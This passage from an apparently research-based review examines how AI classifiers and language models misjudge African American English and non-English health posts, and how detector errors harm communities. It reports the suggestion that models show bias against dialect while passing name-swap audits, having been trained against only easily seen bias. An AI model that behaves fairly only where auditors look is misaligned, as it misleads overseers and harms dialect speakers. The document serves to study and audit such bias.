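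The team also ran both networks on tweets from outside the two collections. On average, the networks rated AAE tweets about twice as likely as white-aligned tweets to be offensive or abusive. For tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, the ratio between African American and white users was about 1.5. The lower figure better reflects what Black users would experience, since many of them write little AAE. Nobody had labelled these tweets for offensiveness, so both comparisons depend on the assumption that tweets in the two dialects are equally toxic on average.

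Davidson and colleagues found gaps in the same direction in classifiers trained on five datasets. But among tweets containing the n-word, one classifier labelled white-aligned tweets as hate speech substantially more often than AAE ones. It had apparently learned something about the context in which people use the word, so it wasn't relying only on a list of bad words.

Sap and colleagues used 1,351 tweets to test whether annotators judge a tweet differently when they know its dialect. One group of crowd workers saw only the text, another also saw the tweet's likely dialect, and a third got instructions to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the text said that 42.5% of tweets in African American English could offend someone. The figure was 33.1% among workers who also saw the dialect and 30.1% among those instructed to consider race. Only the instructions about race significantly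 reduced the share of tweets that workers themselves found offensive.

The experiment shows that context changes labels, but not that the new labels were more accurate. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced. Labels also varied with annotators' beliefs in a 2022 study described in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic.

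### When language models write the labels

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators because they are cheaper than people. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had models such as GPT-4 and Llama-3 label seven hate-speech datasets, then trained classifiers on those labels. The classifiers still had higher false positive rates on AAE tweets than on tweets in Standard American English (SAE), so replacing crowd workers with language models had not removed the bias.

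Okpala and Cheng also tried mentioning dialect in the prompt, much as Sap and colleagues had done with people, but this put even more AAE tweets in categories such as hate and abuse. The reason is unclear, but people who learn a tweet's dialect may reinterpret its words by that community's norms, whereas a language model may associate the dialect's name with hostile text from its training data. A developer who uses a language model to label health posts shouldn't assume that a note about dialect will make the labels fairer.

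### Anger in dialect-heavy tweets

Emotion classifiers make a related mistake. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* collected labels for 875 Los Angeles tweets from 2010 to 2014, about half of them dense in AAE features. Only Black annotators fluent in AAE set the reference labels for that half, so a false positive there means a model reported an emotion the annotators did not find.

SpanEmo, a popular classifier built on BERT, wrongly detected anger in 25% of the tweets with little or no African American English (AAE) and in 60% of the dialect-heavy ones. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from 2024, made this error less often overall, at 12%, but was 2.8 times as likely to make it on dialect-heavy tweets. It also missed joy in those tweets four times as often. Swear words and slurs influenced the models and the annotators who don't speak AAE more than they influenced the annotators who do.

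The ratios are more reliable than the rates, because the team counted an emotion as present whenever SpanEmo scored it at 0.05 or more, a low threshold that would produce many false positives in any dialect. Also, only three annotators spoke AAE, and about a quarter of the dialect-heavy tweets had a label from just one of them. Still, all four of the better models wrongly detected anger more than twice as often on the dialect-heavy tweets.

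### Tests of language models

This kind of bias could be hidden in earlier language models. Live Science's *Common AI models believe racist stereotypes about African Americans* reports an August 2024 study of 12 models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models showed racial bias when asked to judge a speaker from a sample of AAE, but used words such as "brilliant" when asked directly about African Americans.

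In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, between January and March 2026. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about short texts with the same content in Standard American English and African American English (AAE). On average, the models were 9 percentage points more likely to call a message toxic when it was written in AAE, and 15 points more likely to call it angry. All 19 models showed the gap for anger, and 18 showed it for toxicity.

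The question closest to misinformation was whether a text was a credible message. On average, the models rated AAE texts credible 14 points less often, and 14 of the 19 models showed a gap in that direction. But Törnberg tested this on 15 short personal introductions with little that could be checked. A model with no facts to assess can judge only the style, so the result points to a risk in judging credibility from wording but can't show how a model would treat a claim about measles. The AAE versions also used many features from a fixed list, and real writers may use fewer of them.

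Changing the name instead of the dialect had much smaller effects on most questions, and sometimes the opposite effect. All 19 models rated people with typically Black names as slightly more hireable than people with typically white names, yet all 19 rated writers as less hireable when the same kinds of text were in AAE. Törnberg suggests that developers have trained models to avoid the forms of bias that auditors can see most easily. An auditor who tested a health misinformation detector only by swapping authors' names could therefore miss a bias against a dialect.

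Not every test finds a large gap. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, asked three small models to rate the toxicity of statements in 60 varieties of ten languages and language groups. For English, accuracy in dialect differed from accuracy in the standard variety by only 2 to 4 points on average. But the models agreed with human ratings only about half the time, so the small gap partly reflects frequent errors in both dialect and standard varieties. Accuracy also doesn't separate false positives from false negatives.

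Tests that use factual questions are more relevant to judging truth. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) rewrote questions in AAE with Multi-VALUE, the program that Lucas and colleagues used for false claims. They left the answers and any supporting text in SAE. A detector's task is similar when it compares an AAE post with medical evidence in SAE.

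| Questions | Gemma-2B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions from Google users | −3.6 | −2.8 | −1.9 |
| Science exam questions | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Exam questions on 57 subjects | +0.1 | −1.8 | −2.3 |

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the questions were in AAE. These changes are far smaller than the gaps in hate-speech detection. Pan and colleagues emphasise a larger figure, the share of questions a model answered correctly in SAE but got wrong in AAE. For Gemma-2B on the 57-subject exam, this was 15.6%. However, this measure omits gains, and the model's overall accuracy barely changed, so it must have gained about as many correct answers as it lost. The changes still matter to users, even if they cancel out in the average.

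In *EnDive*, Gupta, Cheung and colleagues (2025) tested larger models on AAE and four other dialects. On yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 91.75% in SAE to 88.33% in AAE when it reasoned step by step, and DeepSeek-V3's fell from 91.47% to 90.29% when it answered directly. DeepSeek-V3 was slightly better at classifying film reviews as positive or negative in AAE than in SAE, but its accuracy at working out which noun a pronoun refers to fell from 81.69% to 54.83%, barely better than guessing. This drop may overstate DeepSeek-V3's difficulty with AAE, because GPT-4o rewrote the SAE questions in AAE, and a small change of wording can make it unclear which noun the pronoun refers to.

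Gupta and colleagues also discarded rewrites that stayed close to the SAE original, so their test may be harder for models than ordinary AAE. Other evidence suggests that rewritten text can make tests too easy. *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks* (2024) found that AAE written by people reduced models' performance more than AAE produced by grammatical rules, so the small drops that Pan and colleagues measured may be underestimates.

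All the models in these tests are at least a year old:

| Test | Language models | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Okpala and Cheng | GPT-4, Llama-3 | 2023–2024 |
| Faisal and colleagues | Aya-23, Phi-3 Mini, Mistral-NeMo 8B | 2024 |
| Pan and colleagues | Gemma-2B, Mistral 7B, GPT-4o-mini | 2023–2024 |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-8B | 2024 |
| Törnberg | 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 2024–2025 |

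Newer models may interpret AAE better, but it is less certain that they treat its speakers more fairly, since Törnberg found the gap for anger in every model from nine developers.

### Do cities with more Black residents have higher error rates?

If a classifier wrongly flags more AAE posts, it might produce more false positives in cities where more residents are Black. Lwowski, Rad and Rios (2022) tested this in *Measuring Geographic Performance Disparities of Offensive Language Classifiers*, using 14,090 tweets from 15 US cities, drawn from an early 2020 collection about Covid-19. They trained five types of classifier, from a simple linear model to BERT, on an older set of offensive tweets.

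The classifiers wrongly flagged 15.4% of harmless AAE tweets and 9.2% of harmless SAE tweets. But a city's false positive rate was only weakly correlated with its Black population share (0.10). Averaged across the classifiers, the rate was 16.7% in Phoenix, where about 8% of residents are Black, and 12.8% in Baltimore, where about 58% are.

Lwowski and colleagues give two reasons. Many Black residents seldom use AAE, and local topics also cause errors. For example, the classifiers struggled with the context of phrases such as "Wuhan virus" and missed racist posts about migrants in cities near the Mexican border.

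Arithmetic supports this explanation. If AAE made up 40 percentage points more of the harmless tweets in one city than in another, a 6.2-point gap between dialects would raise that city's false positive rate by only about 2.5 points. The cities' actual rates ranged from 9.3% to 16.7%, so other differences between them could easily hide the effect of dialect. With only 15 cities, the true correlation could plausibly be between about −0.4 and 0.6.

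The city study therefore doesn't cast much doubt on the dialect gap, but it is evidence against using a city's racial make-up to predict how many errors its residents will face. The Los Angeles emotion study seems to conflict with the city study, because several models predicted more anger in neighbourhoods with more Black residents (median correlation 0.27). Neighbourhoods are more uniform than cities, which could make the effect of dialect easier to see. The neighbourhood analysis also counted all predictions of anger, right or wrong, so it did not measure errors.

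### Does the bias carry over to health misinformation?

There is good reason to expect some of the dialect bias found in hate-speech detectors to appear in health misinformation detectors too. Developers build both from the same pretrained models, such as BERT. They often hire similar crowd workers to label the data, and now use similar language models for labelling as well. *The risk of racial bias while tracking influenza-related content on social media* also showed dialect gaps in the classification of flu tweets, where offensiveness plays no part.

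The main objection is that offensiveness depends partly on style, whereas truth depends on content. Whether "I saw his ass yesterday" is offensive depends on who says it and who hears it, but an annotator who is unsure whether the measles shot causes measles can look up the answer. Profanity also accounts for some of the gap in hate-speech detection, as Harris and colleagues found, and there is little reason to think swearing is as strong a clue to a false health claim. The fivefold difference in Sap and colleagues' false positive rates is therefore a poor estimate of the difference to expect in detecting health misinformation.

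How far this objection holds depends on whether the detector examines the content at all. Each consideration leads to different predictions for a detector that relies on style and one that checks evidence:

| Consideration | Detector that relies on style | Detector that checks evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Shared training text | AAE wording shifts the score directly | AAE mainly affects how well the model understands the claim and finds evidence |
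| Similar annotators | The detector learns their misjudgements of AAE as patterns of wording | Their misjudgements matter only where the detector also learned from their labels |
| Shared language models | A lower opinion of AAE's credibility produces false positives | The same tendency matters mainly when evidence is thin or conflicting |
| Truth depends on content | Little protection, because the detector doesn't check the content | Most of the gap should disappear |

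AAE usually pushes hate-speech classifiers towards the harmful label, but it could push a health misinformation detector that relies on style either way. Informal rumours in the training data would make false positives on AAE posts more likely, while polished articles selling fake cures would make false negatives more likely. The tests by Lucas and colleagues fit this view, because whether false positives or false negatives rose in dialect depended on the training data.

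Errors in emotion recognition could also affect health misinformation detectors. Park and colleagues' classifiers for news articles used emotional tone as a feature. If a health detector did the same, had learned that angry posts are often false, and mistook AAE for anger, it would flag some accurate posts as misinformation. No test has measured this effect.

Detectors that check evidence should show smaller gaps, closer to the drops of a few points on factual questions. Their remaining errors would probably involve particular features of grammar. Pan and colleagues found that three grammatical features, including leaving out "is" or "are", each accounted for much of the lost accuracy on the questions where they applied. Negation could also cause errors. An AAE speaker might write, "That shot don't give nobody autism", which accurately says that the vaccine doesn't cause autism. A model that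 treated the two negatives as cancelling out would check the opposite claim, find evidence against it and wrongly flag the post.

Detectors can also fail to find the evidence, as Tang and colleagues' search tests suggest. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) points out that people may rewrite a claim to suit a particular audience, so dialect versions of a false claim are likely to circulate. If the tool that matches posts to old fact-checks doesn't recognise the AAE version, that version may go unlabelled even though the SAE version gets a label. For detectors that check evidence, missed false posts may therefore be a bigger problem for AAE readers than wrongly flagged accurate ones.

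The hate-speech findings apply most directly to the steps before a verdict. No medical source can settle whether a post is worth checking or how harmful it might be, so annotators have to use their own judgement, much as they do when rating offensiveness. If annotators or language models rate AAE posts as angrier or less credible than their SAE equivalents, they may send more of the AAE posts for checking, even if the check itself is fair. More checking would catch more false posts in AAE but also give the system more chances to flag accurate ones.

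An auditor could separate these explanations by running one detector on AAE and SAE versions of the same health claims, first with the text alone and then with the correct medical evidence. If the gap between the two versions disappeared once the detector had the evidence, that would suggest it had relied on style or failed to find the evidence in its own search. If the gap remained, the cause would more likely be misread grammar or a bias against the dialect strong enough to outweigh the evidence.

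## Do detectors work worse in languages other than English?

Detectors often work worse in other languages than in English, and the gap can be much wider than the gaps between English dialects. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) found that a small language model judged 80% of claims correctly in English and 18% in Romanian. On average, the strongest models of early 2026 did nearly as well in other languages as in English. Few of these tests concern health, and even fewer use posts written by members of minority communities.

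### Why performance can fall

Most labelled examples are in English. *Evaluating Health Misinformation in Low-Resource Languages* (Farid, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 43 papers on detecting health misinformation, of which 72% used only English text and two covered more than one language. Developers can train a detector in one language and use it in another, but this works best when the posts in both languages are about similar subjects. In another study the paper describes, detection transferred well between Arabic and Chinese, because both datasets were largely about Covid-19, but poorly between English and Polish, even though those languages are more closely related.

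Fact-checks are also scarce in much of the world. In *The Fairness of Fact-Checking and Its Impact on Social Media*, Adu-Daako and Vardhana (2024) counted 116 active signatories of the International Fact-Checking Network, which accredits fact-checkers, with about seven in Africa and nine in South America. English fact-checks can fill only part of the gap. In *Uncertainty-Aware Estimation of Mis/Disinformation Prevalence on Social Media*, Amarasinghe, Romano and colleagues (2026) cite research in which only about a third of repeated false claims appeared in more than one language.

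This shortage matters because language models depend heavily on finding the right document. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025) found that models were at least 97% accurate when researchers gave them the correct fact-check. Without it, accuracy varied widely by region and was lowest for Africa. Llama 3.3 was even less accurate when it had to query outside sources itself, with the largest drop on African claims.

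Another problem is how models split text into tokens, which are strings of characters that were common in the text used to build the model's vocabulary. The English word "vaccine" may be a single token, while a Bangla word that was rare in that text breaks into many fragments. Some fragments can be smaller than a letter, because the usual encoding stores each Bangla letter as three bytes. The model then has to infer the word's meaning from pieces that mean little on their own.

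Translating posts into English first avoids some of these problems but introduces others. For example, many people in South Asia call diabetes "sugar". If someone posts that neem leaves "cure sugar", a literal translation doesn't mention the disease, so a search may not find the fact-check about neem and diabetes.

People also mix languages and alphabets. A Bangla speaker might write, "Measles vaccine dile jor hoy, doctor bolse normal", meaning "The measles vaccine gives you a fever, the doctor said it's normal." The post is accurate, but it uses Latin letters and several English words. Software might misidentify it as English, and a translation tool might fail to translate "jor" as "fever". This post and the neem post are invented examples. The tests below use tidier text, so they may miss errors of this kind.

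### The Bangla study

Farid and colleagues tested small language models on health misinformation in Bangla, the main language of Bangladesh. They collected transcripts of English-language YouTube and Bitchute videos about mental health, discarded the short ones, and translated the remaining 286 with Microsoft's software. Two native speakers corrected the translations, and a health expert marked the health claims and the misinformation.

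The models had to list the health claims in each transcript and then pick out the false ones. The table gives each model's F1 score and recall, meaning the share of the expert's items it found.

| Model | F1, English | F1, Bangla | Recall, English | Recall, Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 42.4 | 63.8 | 31.3 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.0 | 55.7 | 41.3 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.0 | 23.4 | 23.1 | 15.2 |
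| Ministral-8B | 19.9 | 17.0 | 13.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.7 | 14.9 | 11.7 | 9.2 |

Three of the five models did worse in Bangla than in English, Qwen3-8B did about equally well in both, and Phi-4 did much better in Bangla. Phi-4 probably doesn't understand Bangla better than English. It may have followed the instructions differently in the two runs, for example by listing more claims in one of them. Farid and colleagues suspect that Gemma's vocabulary covers Bangla poorly, but Gemma scored almost as low in English, so poor coverage can explain only a small part of its poor performance.

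The larger problem was that every model missed many claims in both languages. Even Phi-4 missed nearly half in Bangla. The paper mostly describes these scores as measuring how well the models extracted claims, so they are weak evidence of how well the models told true claims from false ones.

A small trial with six of the videos shows how a failure to extract claims can cause a false positive. The team combined expert ratings with a score for Phi-4's performance to sort the videos by risk. An accurate video about recovering from obsessive-compulsive disorder was rated "high risk" because Phi-4 found no claims in it, which the scoring rules penalised heavily. The team intended the rule to send such videos to a human expert, but a platform that acted on the rating automatically would penalise the video despite its accuracy. A video linking vaccines to autism was rated only "moderate risk".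 Farid and colleagues attribute this to its academic vocabulary, which Phi-4 processed easily.

All the videos were originally in English, so the test doesn't measure how well a model handles rumours that start in Bangla. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the field, advises researchers against relying only on tests translated from English, because local health beliefs and access to care also affect what people post.

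### When the evidence is in another language

Shah's test came closer to real fact-checking. It used 190 claims in each of four languages, all from professional fact-checks on a range of topics. Shah gave two small models each claim along with the fact-checker's article, after another model had removed any sentence that gave away the verdict. Shah also used software to translate the Greek and Romanian claims into English.

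| Language | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80.0% | 58.4% |
| German | 70.5% | 63.7% |
| Greek | 24.7% | 46.8% |
| Romanian | 17.9% | 34.2% |
| Greek, translated into English | 64.2% | 51.1% |
| Romanian, translated into English | 50.5% | 42.6% |

None of the claims was true, so the test doesn't measure false positives. A model that called every claim false would have scored 95% in English and 90% in Romanian, so the mix of labels explains little of the gap between those two languages. The German scores are harder to interpret because 81 of the 190 German claims had too little evidence or conflicting evidence, compared with nine in English.

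Llama did about as badly with Romanian articles as with English articles containing false evidence. Its accuracy was 80% with the original English articles and 18% with unaltered Romanian ones. When Shah altered key details in the most relevant sentences of the English articles, accuracy fell to between 17% and 22%, depending on how many sentences were changed.

A detector's accuracy can depend more on the language of the evidence than on the language of the claim. *ORBIT* (2026) tested small models that check claims using both images and text. With English claims, Gemma 4 scored 48.1 when the evidence was in English and 46.6 when it was in Spanish, but only 37.1 in Welsh and 35.3 in Tigrinya, which is close to guessing. Spanish claims with English evidence scored 49.6, slightly better than English claims. An English health post could therefore be hard to check if the only good evidence is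 in Tigrinya.

### Harder languages or harder claims?

A model may score lower in one language because fact-checkers there choose harder claims, not because of the language itself. Shah's translations help to separate these explanations. Translating the Romanian claims into English raised Llama's accuracy by 33 points without changing the claims, so that much of the gap was due to language. Accuracy was still 29 points lower on the translated claims than on the original English ones. Shah attributes this partly to oversimplification and context lost in translation, and the Romanian claims may also have been harder. For Qwen, translation closed only 8 points of a 24-point gap.

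*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, all now old, on 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 49.9% of Serbian claims, 46% of Arabic ones and 41.9% of Polish ones, compared with 17.1% in German and 12.5% in Dutch. The error rate also varied with subject and style. It was 21.9% for health claims and 37.1% for claims about the economy and environment, and it was about twice as high for claims stated as facts as for those expressed as opinions. Models would therefore appear to do worse in a country's language if its fact-checkers mostly examined economic statistics.

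To allow for this, the team used a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of each feature, such as a claim's age, style or original rating, while holding the others constant. The odds of a correct answer were still only 0.43 times as high in Arabic as in English, and 0.58 times as high in Polish. For example, a model that judged 80% of English claims correctly would judge about 63% of comparable Arabic claims correctly. The regression can't adjust for unrecorded differences, such as how much a claim depends on local knowledge, but it is good evidence that language itself affected GPT-3.5's accuracy.

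The most relevant health test, *Evaluating large language models on multilingual vaccine knowledge*, gave 13 models 1,886 multiple-choice questions about vaccines. The models averaged 86.0% in English, 83.7% in Spanish and 80.0% in Chinese. The question sets differed in size, and the Spanish set had only about 245 questions, so the 2.3-point gap between English and Spanish could easily come from which questions were asked. The test also measured knowledge of vaccines rather than the ability to detect misinformation, and a model that knows the right answer may still misread a rumour written as a personal story.

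Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, developed a measure that allows for a question's difficulty. They asked each model the same question ten times in its source language, usually English, and ten times in other languages. If *s* is the share of correct answers in the source language and *t* the average share in the others, they fitted the line

*t* = *m* × *s*

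across all the questions. The slope *m* is the model's score. A value of 1 means that the model does equally well in every language, while at 0.75, a question it gets right eight times out of ten in English would come out right about six times in another language.

The measure can show when an apparent improvement has little to do with language. On a test of factual recall, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B was right 25.4% of the time outside the source language, compared with 18.0% for the smaller GPT-OSS 20B. Both had a slope of about 0.82, which means the larger model knew more facts but was no better at using them in another language.

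### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

Bajpai and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, compared 20 models released between 2024 and 2026. On school mathematics, the median slope rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for the newer ones that had improved. On exam questions requiring reasoning, it rose from 0.75 to 0.93. Some of the increase could be because newer models had seen the test questions in training.

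Factual recall showed no such improvement. Models also did worse on that test when the two languages used different scripts (average slope 0.62) than when they shared one (0.79). A detector that relies on a model's recall of vaccine facts could still work worse in one language than the other, even if the model reasons equally well in both. Bajpai and colleagues consider this less important in practice because models can now search the web.

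*VERITAS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on recent models with web search. It tested models on 1,000 claims that professional fact-checkers had reviewed, all from the first three months of 2026 and too recent to be in the models' training data. Each model rated claims from −1 (false or misleading) to 1 (acceptable as presented). The error is the average squared distance from the reference rating, so 0 is perfect. Answering "not sure" every time would give an error of at most 1.

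| Model, with web search | Error, English | Error, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.172 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.268 | 0.279 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.397 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.261 | 0.393 |
| Qwen 3.5 (397B) | 0.237 | 0.354 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 0.993 | 0.770 |

The gap between English and other languages was small for Claude and both Gemini models, but the errors of GPT-5.2 and Qwen 3.5 were about 50% higher outside English. Without web search, these two models did about equally badly in English and other languages. Searching helped them in all languages, but it helped more in English. This suggests that their trouble in other languages was more with finding or using evidence than with understanding the claims.

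The average for "other languages" can hide large differences, because it combines Spanish and Hindi with languages that have only a few claims in the test. The claims also covered all topics, not just health, and differed from language to language. Rothermel and colleagues had a language model rewrite each claim as a short, complete statement, which would remove much of the slang and mixed language found in ordinary posts. The small gaps therefore don't show that Claude would do as well on a parent's post in Bangla written in Latin letters.

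Tests of less common languages suggest that how much worse a model performs in them now depends largely on which model an operator uses. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asia, Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 86.5 on scientific reasoning in English and 86.1 in languages with little training data, while models with downloadable weights declined sharply. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) had models translate text through a series of languages and scored the result. Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.0 for widely used languages and 79.4 for those with few resources, while GPT-OSS 120B fell from 79.0 to 27.8. A platform that scores millions of posts a day has a strong reason to use a smaller, cheaper model, so its users may not benefit much from improvements in the best models.

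Models have also had more trouble choosing which claims to check in languages other than English. *Multilingual and Cross-Lingual Citation Needed Detection on Wikipedia for Lower-Resource Languages* (2026) tested a similar task, spotting statements that need a citation. GPT-5 scored 79.6 in English and averaged 67.3 in the five languages with the fewest resources. But it scored higher in Romanian (73.8) than in German (68.1), although German has far more training text. Wikipedia's editors may apply different citation standards in different languages, which would affect the scores regardless of how well the model understood the text.

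### Facebook's missing labels in 2020 and 2021

Early in the pandemic, the campaign group Avaaz tried to find out how often Facebook users saw false posts without a warning, which laboratory tests can't show. For *How Facebook can Flatten the Curve of the Coronavirus Infodemic* (2020), it collected 104 posts about Covid-19 in six languages, all making claims that fact-checkers had already found false or misleading. Avaaz recorded which posts had no warning label on 7 April 2020.

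| Language | Posts | Posts without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| Italian | 19 | 13 (68%) |
| Portuguese | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| English | 45 | 13 (29%) |
| Arabic | 9 | 2 (22%) |
| French | 7 | 1 (14%) |

The English counts are calculated from Avaaz's totals. Overall, 51% of the posts in other languages had no label, compared with 29% of the English ones. However, Facebook labelled larger shares of the Arabic and French posts than of the English ones. The samples are too small to rank the languages. If seven out of ten posts are unlabelled, the Wilson method gives a range of 40% to 89% for the true rate, and even that range assumes a random sample, which Avaaz did not use.

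These figures measured Facebook's whole enforcement system, including the human fact-checkers, whereas a classifier's error rate would cover only part of it. A post could lack a label because no partner organisation had checked the claim, because the software failed to match the post to an existing fact-check, or because Facebook was slow to act. Of the 43 unlabelled posts, 28 repeated claims that one of Facebook's partners had already debunked, so the failure came after the fact-check. The other 15 had been checked only by organisations that were not Facebook partners. A Spanish-language video claiming that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan was fact-checked after nine days and labelled 13 days later.

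Avaaz repeated the exercise a year later with 135 posts in five languages. In *Left Behind* (2021), it reported that Facebook had neither labelled nor removed 56% of the non-English posts, compared with 26% of the English posts that US fact-checkers had debunked. Between the two studies, the share of posts without any action rose from 14% to 58% in French and fell from 70% to 33% in Spanish. Avaaz thought the attention to Spanish misinformation around the 2020 US election might have helped reduce the Spanish figure. Small samples could also produce such swings, so the overall gap between English and other languages is more reliable than the figure for any one language.

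Both Avaaz studies are out of date, because Meta has since ended fact-checking in the United States and has probably changed its matching software. They also covered only false posts, so they can't show whether Facebook wrongly labelled accurate posts more often in some languages.

### What EU law requires platforms to publish

Avaaz had to build its own samples because Facebook did not publish the data. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms adopted in 2022, now requires some disclosure. Article 15 requires platforms to report how they use automated tools to moderate content, including the tools' precise purposes, indicators of their accuracy and their possible error rate. Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months and to break down the accuracy indicators by each official language of the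 member states. They must also report their human moderation staff by language.

In principle, a reader could use these reports to compare automated moderation in Polish and French. They are much less useful for studying health misinformation or minority groups:

- Platforms have to sort their moderation decisions by the type of rule broken, but they don't have to give accuracy for each combination of rule and language. One accuracy figure for Polish may cover spam, nudity and false health claims together.
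- Arabic and Somali are not official languages of any member state, so platforms can leave them out, however many people in the EU speak them.
- The Act does not ask for error rates by ethnicity, migration status or dialect.

The Act also doesn't specify how to calculate accuracy. Suppose a tool removes 1,000 Slovak posts and moderators later restore 20 of them. The platform could report an accuracy of 98%, but that figure is the tool's precision, and it would be the same whether the tool had missed 10 false posts or 10,000.

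Platforms' reports on their actions against disinformation have been hard to use in practice. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis which found that it was unclear which countries 40% of the reported actions covered, and that 68% had no measure of the outcome. Both figures cover disinformation in general, not health alone, and neither is an error rate. Meta's count of 49.34 million fact-check labels in the EU in 2025 likewise doesn't show how many labels were wrong or how many false posts went unlabeled.

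### Can outsiders run their own audit?

Article 40 of the Act lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms. Amarasinghe and colleagues used data from a project that requested access in 2025 to measure misinformation on six platforms in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. Only LinkedIn provided random samples of posts. On the other platforms, the project had to find posts by searching for about 100 keywords per language, so it could miss rumours that used unexpected words. The choice of keywords sometimes added more uncertainty than sampling error did.

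Professional fact-checkers then assessed about 500 posts per platform in each country, with widely viewed posts more likely to be selected. An auditor could also record which of the false posts had a warning label, and so estimate how often audiences in each language see false claims without one. But health was only one of five topics. If 10% of the 500 posts were false and a fifth of those were about health, the auditor would have ten false health posts per platform in each country, no more than Avaaz had in Spanish.

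A larger sample of this kind would still measure the whole enforcement system, as Avaaz did. To test the classifier alone, an auditor would need the score it gave each post, including posts it did not flag, and the threshold in use at the time. Users can't see the scores or the threshold, so outsiders can audit the classifier only if the platform shares both.

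## Who is harmed when a detector errs?

When a detector flags a parent's accurate post about a fever after a measles shot, the parent loses credibility, and other parents lose an account that might have reassured them. When the detector misses the rumour that the shot gives children measles, the harm falls on people who believe the rumour, and on any child who goes unvaccinated as a result, rather than on the person who posted it. A community can suffer both errors if the detector flags its members' accurate posts and leaves the rumours in their feeds unlabelled.

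### What each person is owed

Neumann and colleagues classify these harms using a framework based on informational justice, in which authors, readers, subjects and suppliers of evidence each have their own claim to fair treatment.

| Role | Kind of justice | What it requires | How a detector can violate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Participatory | A fair chance to be heard | It flags one group's accurate posts more often |
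| Reader | Distributive | A fair share of good information | It misses more of the false posts a group reads, or removes accurate ones |
| Subject of the post | Recognitional | A fair and accurate portrayal | It lets false claims about a group circulate without a warning |
| Supplier of evidence | Epistemic | Being believed as much as one's knowledge deserves | It ignores a community's reports or its reliable sources |

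A change that helps authors can hurt readers. Neumann and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which reportedly relaxed some of its standards after conservatives complained that its misinformation labels were biased. Conservative authors gained more freedom, but their readers, many of them also conservative, became more likely to see misinformation. A platform that relaxed its standards for posts in African American English (AAE) to avoid wrongful flags could likewise expose AAE readers to more misinformation.

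The likely harm also depends on the stage of detection. When a system scores posts for check-worthiness, the main danger is neglect, because a score based on public interest favours the majority's concerns and gives little weight to reports from a small community, such as Haitian immigrants in one city. Selecting a post for a check does its author little harm unless the check is wrong.

Limiting a system's search for evidence to trusted sources can leave some communities out. Neumann and colleagues counted about 136 fact-checking organisations per billion people in North America, compared with 25 in Africa and 19 in Asia. Some systems also weight evidence by crowd ratings of websites. A reliable community clinic that few raters have heard of could get a low rating, which would be unfair to the clinic and deprive its patients of relevant evidence.

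A wrong verdict has the most visible effects, and a missed falsehood can be disastrous for the people it is about. In the worst case that Neumann and colleagues cite, WhatsApp rumours convinced people in India that some strangers were dangerous, and a mob murdered the strangers. A detector like Facebook's could not have read the rumours, because WhatsApp encrypts its messages, but the case shows how dangerous a false claim about someone can be. The paper's framework identifies possible harms but does not measure how often they occur.

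### From a missed post to an unvaccinated child

Several things have to happen before a missed post affects anyone's health. For the measles rumour, the chain looks like this:

unvaccinated children = parents × share who see the rumour × share of those who come to believe it × share of believers who skip the shot because of it

A gap in error rates between two communities can't by itself show how unequal the harm is, because harm also depends on how many people see the misinformation, believe it and act on it. Suppose a community has 10,000 parents with one child each. If 20% see a vaccine rumour, 10% of those believe it and 20% of the believers skip the shot, 40 children go unvaccinated. In a second community of the same size, the detector misses more copies, so 40% of parents see the rumour. If everything else is equal, 80 children go unvaccinated. But if the second community's parents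 are half as likely to believe the rumour, the number falls to 40, and if they are twice as likely, it rises to 160.

Researchers have mostly studied these links one at a time, using surveys, which can show that two things are correlated but rarely that one causes the other.

### Who sees false health claims?

Some groups use social media for health information more than others, so they have more chances to see misinformation that a detector misses. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 31% used social media for health information or advice at least once a month. The share was 42% among Hispanic adults, 39% among Black adults and 40% among people with incomes of $40,000 a year or less.

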